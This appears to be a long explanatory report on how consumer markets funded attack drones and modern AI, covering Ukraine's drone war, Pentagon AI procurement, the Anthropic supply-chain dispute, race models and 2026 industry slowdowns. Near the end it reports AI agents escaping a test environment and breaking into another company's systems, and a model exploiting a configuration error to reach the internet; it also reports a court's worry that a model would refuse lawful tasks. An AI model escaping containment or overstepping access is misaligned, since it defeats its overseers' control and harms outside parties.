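Buyers of phones, laptops, games consoles and toys funded the development of most of the parts in a small attack drone years before any army placed a large order for one. The war in Ukraine then created demand for millions of these drones. Artillery caused most of the casualties in 2022, but Ukrainian officials now attribute about 70% of the Russian casualties they count to drones.

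### Parts made for other products

A quadcopter has four propellers and steers by changing how fast each one turns. It is unstable, and no pilot could correct four motors quickly enough by hand. A small computer has to measure the aircraft's movements hundreds of times a second and adjust the motors. A cheap quadcopter therefore needed several cheap parts, each of which had another market first:

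- Apple put an accelerometer in the first iPhone in 2007 and a gyroscope in the iPhone 4 in 2010. Hobbyists could soon buy one chip with both sensors for a few dollars.
- Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991. Laptops, phones and electric cars created much larger markets, and the price of a battery pack fell by nearly 90% between 2010 and 2020.
- Disk drives and model aircraft already used small brushless motors with strong magnets.
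- Phones and security systems created the market for tiny cameras, while Wi-Fi and remote-controlled models did the same for radio links.
- In 2010 a hobbyist published MultiWii, free flight software that used motion sensors from Nintendo's Wii games console. Betaflight, a later free program popular with drone racers, is now common in Ukrainian attack drones, as Righetti and Boulanin note.

The French company Parrot and the Chinese company DJI turned such parts into products that anyone could fly.

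| Quadcopter | Launched | Price | Advertised flight time | Advertised radio range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot AR.Drone | 2010 | $299 | 12 minutes | 50 metres |
| DJI Phantom | 2013 | $679 | 10 minutes | 300 metres |
| DJI Mavic Pro | 2016 | $999 | 27 minutes | 7 km |
| DJI Mavic 3 | 2021 | $2,199 | 46 minutes | 15 km |

Each new model cost more than the last but was much better value. Flight time grew steadily, by about 13% a year. Meanwhile, other hobbyists were building stripped-down racing drones, which they flew wearing goggles that showed the view from the drone's camera. By about 2016, a racer could build one for a few hundred dollars.

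### Why armed forces bought something else

Armed forces had flown unmanned aircraft for decades, but they bought small numbers of expensive ones. The American Predator first flew in 1994. Its larger successor, the Reaper, costs around $30 million, the price of 60,000 attack drones at $500 each.

Schneider (2023) argues in *Investing in Emerging Technologies* that money and technical progress often mattered less than whether a new system fit a military service's identity. The American services prioritized crewed aircraft and ships, and unmanned systems without an advocate inside a service tended to stagnate. Companies had little reason to develop unmanned systems the Pentagon hadn't asked for. General Atomics developed the Predator without such a request, but many people resisted arming it until the attacks of 11 September 2001.

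Schneider finds that wars repeatedly revived unmanned weapons that the armed services had neglected. Torpedoes, for example, made little progress between the world wars and improved again only when the navy needed them.

### From scouting to attack

In 2014, when Russian-backed forces seized part of eastern Ukraine, Ukrainian volunteers bought or built small drones and used them to find targets for artillery. Two years later, Islamic State was dropping grenades from commercial quadcopters in Iraq. After the full invasion of February 2022, the Russian and Ukrainian armies used quadcopters to find artillery targets and drop grenades. DJI suspended sales to both countries that April, but intermediaries kept supplying them.

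Pilots also began fixing explosives to racing drones and flying them into their targets. These first-person-view, or FPV, drones can chase a vehicle at over 100 kilometres an hour or fly through a doorway, and each is used only once. Both armies were using them in large numbers by the end of 2023.

The obvious defence was to jam the radio link between pilot and drone. The link is weakest just before impact, when the drone is far from its pilot and close to any jammer near the target, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot is five kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 100 metres from it, the jammer's signal is 2,500 times as strong when it reaches the drone.

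Drone makers first responded to jamming by changing frequencies, and their opponents built jammers for the new ones. In the spring of 2024 Russian units began using drones connected to their pilots by a hair-thin optical fibre, a product of the telecommunications industry, which unwinds as the drone flies. The fibre carries the picture and the pilot's commands, so radio jammers have no effect. But the weight of the spool reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry, and the fibre can snag or break. Ukrainian units were using such drones widely about a year after Russian units began using them.

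Another way to deal with signal loss is software that recognises and follows a target. The pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, and the drone steers itself through the last part of the flight even if the connection drops. In most cases a person still chooses the target.

Nobody has systematically measured how long a new method stays effective. Daniel Patt, an American defence analyst, told Congress in 2024 that a satellite-guided artillery shell hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. Drone makers also say that new methods work for weeks or months. Ukrainian companies can redesign domestically made parts within days, while changes to foreign parts can take months, according to an analyst quoted in ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026).

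The contest extends to larger, long-range drones. Ukraine built cheap interceptor drones to catch Russia's propeller-driven ones, and Russia then introduced jet-powered versions that most interceptors can't catch. Russia fired 530 of the jet-powered drones in August 2026. Ukraine's prime minister said Russia could launch up to 6,500 in November, according to Kyiv Independent's *China tightens export controls on components for Russian drones*.

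### Millions of drones

The Ukrainian figures below come from Ukrainian officials, and the Russian figures for 2023 and 2024 come from President Putin.

| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 300,000 | About 140,000 |
| 2024 | About 2.2 million | Over 1.5 million |
| 2025 | About 4 million | About 2 million FPV drones planned, according to Ukrainian intelligence |
| 2026 | 10 million a year | No official total, but probably millions |

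President Zelensky claimed in July 2026 that Ukraine produces 10 million drones a year (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). His target is 20 million.

These numbers show enormous growth, but they are too rough for much finer comparisons because officials mix production with capacity and don't always count the same kinds of drone. In UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026 and even more bombers and interceptors, which together would far exceed Zelensky's total.

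Purchases are also easy to confuse with production. The Kyiv Independent headline *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) gets both the measure and the percentage wrong. The ministry had said that deliveries to its procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, which is a rise of about 270% in deliveries, not production.

A basic FPV drone cost about $400 to $500 in 2023 and still costs hundreds of dollars. Long fibre spools and thermal cameras add to the price. If the table is roughly right, Ukraine's cumulative production, counted from the start of 2023, will double nearly six times between the end of 2023 and the end of 2026. At Wright's rate of a 20% fall in cost per doubling, a $450 drone should then cost about $125.

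Wartime orders affected the number of drones more than their price, probably because the parts had already become cheap before the war. Phone and toy makers had bought so many sensors and cameras that even several million drones added little to the factories' experience of making them. Armies also kept asking for longer range and better radios.

### How many casualties drones cause

Ukraine's General Staff reported that 46,230 Russian soldiers were killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026. It attributed 32,739 of these casualties, or 71%, to drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026) reports that Oleksiy Melnyk of the Razumkov Center, a Kyiv research group, put the share at 70 to 80% in May. Melnyk used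 to work for the defence ministry, so his estimate may not be an independent check on the General Staff's figure.

*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) gives a higher figure of 95%, from the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. This is drones' share of battlefield strikes, which may not injure anyone.

The ministry says it has video of every casualty it attributes to a drone, and that Brave1, a government body for defence technology, checks the recordings. But units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment, which gives them a reason to claim as many as they can. Drones, unlike shells, also film their own attacks, so the ministry may credit the drone when both contributed. Russia publishes no comprehensive figures to check the count against.

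Drones probably cause most Russian casualties, since the Ukrainian count would have to be badly wrong for the true share to be below half. The exact percentage is much less certain.

### What jumped, and why

The parts improved gradually, but the battlefield changed greatly within about two years. Early in 2025, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

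The cost of a precise attack gives a rough idea of the size of the jump. The same researchers estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. At $500 a drone, that works out to between $1,250 and $2,500 for each one that reaches its target. A Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, costs at least $80,000. If such missiles got 5% cheaper every year, they would take another 68 to 81 years to match the drones' cost per target reached.

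This comparison favors the drone, because a Javelin has a bigger warhead and a tank may survive several drones. If it takes five, the jump shrinks to between 36 and 50 years, which would still be a jump by AI Impacts' definition, though not a large one. The 5% is also a generous assumption.

Low cost made the change possible, since an army can afford to spend $500 on attacking one soldier but not $80,000. But cost doesn't explain why the change happened when it did, because racing drones were already cheap enough by about 2016, seven years before armies used them in large numbers.

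Levinthal's account of wireless, in which an existing technology moves to a new application, fits the events better. The first FPV attack drones were almost the same as hobbyists' racing drones, and armies then paid for longer range, resistance to jamming and night cameras. But the theory doesn't explain why the change came in 2022 and 2023 rather than after the fighting in Iraq.

A shortage of artillery shells probably sped up Ukraine's adoption of FPV drones, but it can't be the main cause. Ukraine ran very low on shells in the winter of 2023–24, while the US Congress delayed military aid, and drones replaced some of the missing fire. However, Russia adopted FPV drones too, even though it was firing several times as many shells, and Ukraine kept increasing its drone orders after more shells arrived.

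The war best explains the timing, because it gave two large armies an urgent need and the money to meet it. As with American aircraft in 1943, combat needs determined the orders. The US Army could have bought the same parts in 2016, but it had no comparable need and did not start buying attack drones in bulk until much later.

Outsiders had far more warning of small drones than of the atomic bomb, because the drones were on sale and the attacks in Iraq were public. In 2020 Cronin listed drones among the cheap, widely available technologies that she thought would together matter as much to future warfare as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. She cited college students building semi-autonomous quadcopters as an example of the tinkering involved. But her list also included gene editing and 3D printing, so she was giving a general warning rather than forecasting FPV drones.

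### The case against a revolution

Stephen Biddle, an American scholar of warfare, argued in 2023 that new technology had not revolutionised the war in Ukraine. He wrote that tank loss rates were similar to those of the Second World War, and that the success of attacks still depended largely on how well each side used cover, dispersed its troops and prepared its defences.

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew FPV drones in Ukraine, made a more practical objection in 2025. He recorded that 43% of his unit's flights hit their target, or 20 to 30% if he counted missions the unit had to turn down because of weather, faults or jamming. Many flights attacked targets that another weapon had already hit, and he thought mortars could often have done the job faster and more cheaply. One unit's record may not be typical, but RUSI's estimate of failures suggests this one was not unusually bad.

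Monthly casualty figures also give the sceptics some support. Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026) lists Ukraine's own figures for Russian casualties from drones, which varied between about 26,000 and 34,000 a month from January to September 2026 with no clear upward trend, despite the huge deliveries. At 10 million drones a year, Ukraine is making about 28 for every casualty it claims. Many of those drones scout, attack vehicles or intercept other drones, so this ratio isn't a hit rate, but it suggests that extra drones now add less than the early ones did.

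One reason is that soldiers have adapted. According to Firsov, Russian assault groups once had dozens of people and now often have only a few. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* uses the term "fallacy of the last move" for expecting a new weapon to give a permanent advantage when the enemy can respond.

However, Biddle wrote before most of the growth in drone production, and his comparison of tank losses is now out of date. In September 2026 a Ukrainian military spokesman said that Russia had largely stopped using tanks and other heavy equipment in assaults. By then, drones could find and destroy vehicles up to 20 kilometres from the front. Russia's abandonment of its usual way of attacking suggests that drones were more than a small improvement in Ukraine's weapons.

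The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that Russia lost about eight soldiers for each Ukrainian lost in the first half of 2026, compared with two or three earlier in the war. It attributes the increase mainly to drones. 24 Chasa's *Център за анализи* (2026), a Bulgarian report on the study, cautions that nobody can verify the casualty figures independently.

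Much of the disagreement over whether drones are a revolution comes from what people mean by the word. Drones quickly changed which weapons cause most losses and how soldiers move near the front. They have not given either army a reliable way to break through, and hiding and spreading out still work, as Biddle would expect. The evidence that drones suddenly changed tactics is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they changed what decides wars.

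### American orders and Chinese parts

Other countries are now trying to buy small drones in bulk. The Pentagon launched a programme called Drone Dominance in December 2025 and planned to spend $1 billion on it, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). Companies compete in a series of trials, and those with higher scores receive larger orders. In the second round, in August 2026, drones had to find and hit targets at close quarters or from 15 kilometres away, sometimes at night. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* reports separate tests against jamming.

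Competitive drone racers founded Neros in 2023, and the company has since won the close-quarters trial and a Pentagon order for 14,000 drones. Its winning model can fly itself to a target the operator has selected.

The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the second round, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). Ukraine makes that many in a little over two days at the rate Zelensky claims. Defense Daily's *Perennial Autonomy, Neros Take Top Spots In Drone Dominance Gauntlet II Competitions* values the round at $300 million. That is about $5,000 a drone, roughly ten times the price of a basic Ukrainian one.

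American law is one reason for the difference, because it keeps Chinese components out of the military's drones. Eleven companies won first-round orders for 22,320 drones, all due within four and a half months. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that after more than five months they had delivered 13,440, and only three companies had finished. Roblin thinks the likely cause was a shortage of motors, batteries, sensors and chips from permitted suppliers.

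Officials expected a shortage and hoped it would encourage firms to build component factories. They are using procurement to create an industry, much as the Minuteman and Apollo programs did for chips. But Texas Instruments and Fairchild didn't have to catch up with a foreign industry that was already selling the same product cheaply worldwide.

Armies that buy drones must also train soldiers to use them. By mid-September the US Army had supplied 10,000 attack drones and was distributing another 30,000, enough for every squad. MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones* (2026) reports that the Army still had to qualify pilots at squad level and train them to cope with jamming.

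Europe has put more of its money into Ukraine's own industry. CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026) describes an EU package of about €6 billion for Ukrainian drones. In April 2026 the EU reportedly granted an exemption that lets Ukraine use more components from outside Europe, including Chinese ones.

Ukraine has reduced its dependence on Chinese drone parts, but it is unclear by how much. The share of its imported drone parts that came directly from China fell from nearly 90% in early 2024 to 28% in the first eight months of 2026, according to customs data in the ABC News report. But many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were probably made in China. Ukrainian firms can assemble batteries and motors, but they import the cells and magnets. An executive at TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, said that using only Western parts could raise costs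 by as much as 60% and cut production by a similar proportion.

Russia also depends on Chinese parts, so China's factories supply both sides and its government can influence how much each receives. On 18 November 2026 China began requiring export licences for more drones and components, including some autopilots, radios, jet engines and electric motors. The motor rules cover motors of at least 48 volts and three kilowatts, according to Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026). Ordinary FPV drones usually have smaller motors that run at about half that voltage, so these motor rules mostly affect larger drones.

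Ukraine's commissioner for sanctions welcomed the rules but said they left out many parts that Russia uses, such as navigation modules, anti-jamming antennas and stabilised cameras. The rules could also hurt Ukraine more than Russia. Militarnyi points out that Russia may get the Chinese government's approval for its purchases, while Ukraine, which has weaker ties with Beijing, could face delays, inspections and higher costs.

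## Artificial intelligence: commercial money and military demand

Modern AI, like the small drone, runs on hardware that consumers paid for first. The main AI programs are neural networks, which consist of many simple numerical units joined by adjustable connections. Engineers train a network by showing it examples and adjusting the connections until its answers improve. Training takes an enormous number of calculations, and most of them run on types of chips first made for video games.

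### From games to neural networks

A video game redraws its picture dozens of times a second, and each time the computer must calculate the colour of a million or more points. The calculation for one point hardly depends on the others. An ordinary processor does a few calculations at once, very quickly, but a graphics chip finishes the picture sooner because it has hundreds or thousands of slower units that all do the same calculation on different numbers.

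Military money helped computer graphics at the start. The Pentagon's research agency funded the University of Utah group that worked out much of the field around 1970, and flight simulators were an early market. But from the mid-1990s gamers paid for most of the improvement. Nvidia, a Californian company founded in 1993, sold them a faster graphics chip every year or so.

Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. Each entry in the result can be calculated separately, just as a graphics chip calculates the points in a picture. Researchers who noticed this in the early 2000s had to write their calculations as graphics operations. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let people program its chips directly. Two years later Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford University reported that a graphics chip could train some networks up to 70 times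 as fast as an ordinary processor. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto trained a network to recognise objects in photographs in less than a week, using two gaming cards that cost about $500 each. In that year's main competition, the network's five best guesses missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

This was a change of application of the kind Levinthal described. Researchers first used the same chips as gamers, and the new customers then paid for different features, such as more memory and special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. In the year to January 2023, Nvidia's sales were about $15 billion to data centres and $9 billion to gamers, the first full year in which data centres spent more. Unlike the first integrated circuits, graphics chips never depended on missile programmes to buy them at high prices,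 because millions of gamers would pay a few hundred dollars for one.

### Who pays now

The amounts below are for different years and cover different things, so they give only a sense of scale.

| Buyer | What the money is for | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | All capital spending planned for 2026, much of it on data centres | 725 |
| Pentagon | Autonomous systems and AI, requested for the 2026 budget year | 13.4 |
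| Pentagon | Agreements with four AI companies, mid-2025 | 0.8 at most |
| Alibaba, a Chinese technology company | Cloud computing and AI, yearly average of a three-year plan from 2025 | About 18 |
| Chinese armed forces | AI equipment, estimate for 2020 | Over 1.6 |

The companies' figure adds up their plans as of their first-quarter results, and some have since raised them. It is 54 times the Pentagon's request. The true ratio could be lower, because the companies also build warehouses and offices, or higher, because about 70% of the Pentagon's money was for flying drones. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for much more, over $50 billion for autonomous warfare alone, though Congress has to approve the money. That is still less than a tenth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

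China does not publish its spending on military AI. The estimate in the table comes from analysts at Georgetown University, who in 2021 searched public purchasing records for contracts that mentioned AI. They couldn't count secret contracts, and the figure is now years out of date. The true amount may be several times larger, but it would have to be more than ten times larger to match what Alibaba alone planned to spend each year.

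The money for AI comes overwhelmingly from commerce. Bowne (2023) writes in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* that industry funds and develops AI mainly for civilian uses, and that the Pentagon lags far behind companies in adopting it. If every army had stopped buying AI in 2025, the companies building data centres would have lost very little revenue and would probably have built almost as many.

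Military demand may still affect the pace by influencing government policy. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that American companies have raced to build more powerful models with the blessing of a White House that doesn't want to lose its lead over China. A government that expects AI to decide future wars has a reason to help the industry and avoid slowing it down, even if its army buys little. Adding up contracts could therefore understate the military's influence, though nobody has measured how much faster this makes progress.

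### Buying the same models as everyone else

Armies used to order weapons to their own specifications. The Pentagon now buys general AI models that the public also uses, but research by Bowne, an American military lawyer, suggests that its contracts make this harder. Bowne surveyed and interviewed people who make business decisions at AI firms. They generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer but disliked its contracts, which set fixed requirements and follow rules unknown in the commercial market. They preferred agreements that both sides could negotiate quickly and change during the work. Firms that wanted nothing to do with the military may have been less likely to take part, so the survey could overstate the industry's enthusiasm for working with the Pentagon.

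In June and July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements of this more flexible kind with OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, and Elon Musk's xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million. Their combined maximum of $800 million equals about ten hours of the capital spending that the big technology companies planned for 2026.

The Pentagon had been using Claude since March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

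The disagreement became public in February 2026, when President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March Hegseth sent the company two notices, under two laws, declaring it a supply chain risk. By then OpenAI had announced an agreement for classified work, which it said kept similar limits. In May the Pentagon announced agreements to run AI from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, on its classified networks.

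Anthropic challenged the notices in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of them and found that the Pentagon had punished the company for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) attributes much of the difference to the wording of the laws. The law behind the first notice concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a security system, while the law behind the second covers manipulation by "any person".

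The Washington judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but considered them irrelevant. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and within the contract. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Other parts of the government can still buy it.

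Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

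Chipmakers in the 1970s could turn down military work once they had other customers, and Anthropic was in a similar position. Losing a contract worth at most $200 million would hardly have hurt it. But the company says being designated a security risk has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The Pentagon spends too little on AI to influence a large AI company as a customer, but it can influence one through its power over thousands of other suppliers.

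### A slow change through the whole economy

Much writing on military AI compares it to nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, think electricity is a better comparison. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, which means it has a lot of room to improve, many industries use it for many different purposes, and its full benefits depend on changes in other technologies. Nearly every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things, so they don't qualify. Ding and Dafoe also exclude aircraft, which are dual-use and kept improving for decades, because aircraft engines have a limited range of uses.

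These technologies are slow because they require other changes. Early factories drove all their machines from one steam engine, through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came after owners rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

Ding and Dafoe expect AI to spread through armed forces much as electricity did. Inventors had produced the electric dynamo by 1871 and the steam turbine generator by 1884, but armies and navies took decades to adopt electricity widely, in radios, searchlights, submarines and the aiming of guns. Electricity also helped them indirectly by making civilian factories more productive, which let a country make more weapons.

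On this theory, countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology benefit most. In 1904 the Russian military was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat. But Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and its forces couldn't take full advantage of electricity. To check that Russia was not simply behind in everything, Ding and Dafoe also look at how well it kept up with Britain in submarines, which depend less on the wider economy.

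The evidence comes mostly from one technology, electricity, and AI may spread faster because software needs no new wiring in each building. The Pentagon was using Claude about two years after its public release, but that is only equivalent to installing the first electric motor. Small drones transformed tactics in Ukraine within about two years, which seems to contradict the theory that such changes are slow. However, drones are a much narrower product than AI, and their users were fighting for survival.

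If Ding and Dafoe are right, the commercial spending in the table will matter more to military strength in the long run than the defence budgets will. That also makes AI development harder to slow down, because a government that delayed its commercial AI industry would think it was weakening its future army.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition can make developers careless. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

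The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Extra safety benefits a team directly only if it wins, and each of n similar teams has a 1/n chance of winning. But each small addition to s lowers that chance by 1/μ times as much, and winning is worth e·s more to the team than losing. The benefit and the cost balance when:

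s = μ / (n·e)

If this is more than 1, every team takes complete precautions. Otherwise, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity halves each team's safety. A small μ also reduces safety, because teams of nearly equal skill can gain more by taking fewer precautions.

A team's level of safety, s, depends on what it knows about its rivals. A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses s = c / (1 + e(n − 1)), where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams, so weak teams take the fewest precautions. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team can raise s only to L/e, where L is its lead over the second team. A higher level would tempt the second team to cut its own precautions and overtake. The table applies these formulas to capabilities between 0 and 2 and the greatest possible enmity.

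| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the two-team race, both teams take complete precautions when they know neither team's capability, but once they know they are close, neither can do so without risking defeat. Armstrong and colleagues call this effect of information surprising. However, more information does not always increase the danger. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability, but 42% when each knows both. Knowing a rival's capability can therefore make some races safer, although knowing neither capability is safer still.

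The percentages depend entirely on the assumptions and are no guide to the real risk. The model allows only one winner, and safety never helps a team to win. Real AI companies share a market, and a customer may leave a supplier whose system behaves badly. Teams in the model also can't make agreements with each other. If inspectors could check each team's precautions as well as its capability, better information might make all the teams safer.

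Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says his company tries to get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. For example, he asks recruits who came because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the technique but points out that Anthropic's example matters only if it also builds some of the most advanced models, and that building them makes its rivals build faster. Both effects are plausible, and there is no good measure of which is larger.

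### Is it an arms race?

An arms race usually means that rival countries are rapidly increasing their military spending in response to each other. Paul Scharre, an American analyst of military technology, argued in 2021 that AI didn't fit this definition, because armed forces spent far too little on it to qualify. Ding and Dafoe make the related complaint that people who talk of an AI arms race treat a general-purpose technology as if it were a single weapon.

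Scharre's argument was strong when he made it. Even in 2026, the Pentagon requested only a little over 1% of the defence budget for autonomy and AI. A jump to more than $50 billion in one year would look much more like an arms race, especially if China did the same. But most of that money would go to buying drones, not to training general models, where the commercial competition is.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has a different objection, about incentives. In an ordinary arms race, a country that stops while its rival continues ends up weaker. She argued in 2023 that AI might be more like a crowd standing on thin ice, with treasure on the far shore. Anyone who runs may break the ice under everyone, themselves included, so it makes little sense to run first just because others might run. In the terms of the model, she doubts that the teams are right to put e close to 1. Racing is hard to justify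 if a rival's safe success is nearly as good as one's own.

Companies and governments may still behave as though they are in an arms race. Believing that nobody can stop the race may help it continue, as MacKenzie argued about missile accuracy. But in 2026 many of the people building AI tried to slow down.

### The companies' attempts to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They were mainly worried that AI systems would soon automate AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means for a pause, since no reliable way yet exists to slow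 all the leading developers together. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

OpenAI soon had to slow down anyway. In July, some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and moved resources to safety.

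In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the whole AI industry to slow down. He wrote that he had previously thought investing in risk prevention was enough, but that AI had been advancing so quickly since the summer that companies also had to improve their models more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

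A public agreement like this should have helped if each company wanted to slow down but feared that its rivals wouldn't. But Huamani and Chan list several obstacles, including foreign competition, the companies' desire for profit and Trump's opposition. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would wait. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, told Huamani and Chan that the industry could start judging success as airlines do, partly by how long they have gone without a crash.

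OpenAI paused training again that month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but other reports say 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the pause ended on 1 October, which fits the later date better. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems. They found several, including previously unknown flaws in software it used. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training its most advanced models without internet access.

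The August and September pauses lasted less than four weeks in total. OpenAI stopped both times because its own security had failed, and it would have had reason to stop even without competitors. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company will give up an advantage to slow the pace.

Anthropic's next step was a better test. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) described voluntary measures and proposed principles for legislation. Anthropic had postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had forced it to. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving models to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, so the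 delay to the next model may be shorter than six weeks. Anthropic also had plenty of money to continue afterwards, having raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on 19 November.

Amodei now wants the law to require similar caution from everyone. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Independent testers would examine each model, and a regulator could block a dangerous one. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, which would directly slow the automation of research that the July signatories feared.

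OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different idea on the same day. They want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before they pass each level. Such limits would require an agreed way to measure intelligence far above the human level, which nobody has.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports his argument that audits and assessments cost about the same for any model, so big laboratories can afford them and small ones can't. This is a serious problem for rules that cover every model, but less so for rules that cover only the most expensive ones. A leading company does benefit if the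 law slows its competitors, but that doesn't show that the danger is invented, and Anthropic began its own delay without waiting for such a law.

### What the governments did

Trump rejected calls for new restrictions in September and said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". On 29 September the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Ya Libnan notes that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

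Trump has been more willing to talk to China. After he met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would go on competing, but that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

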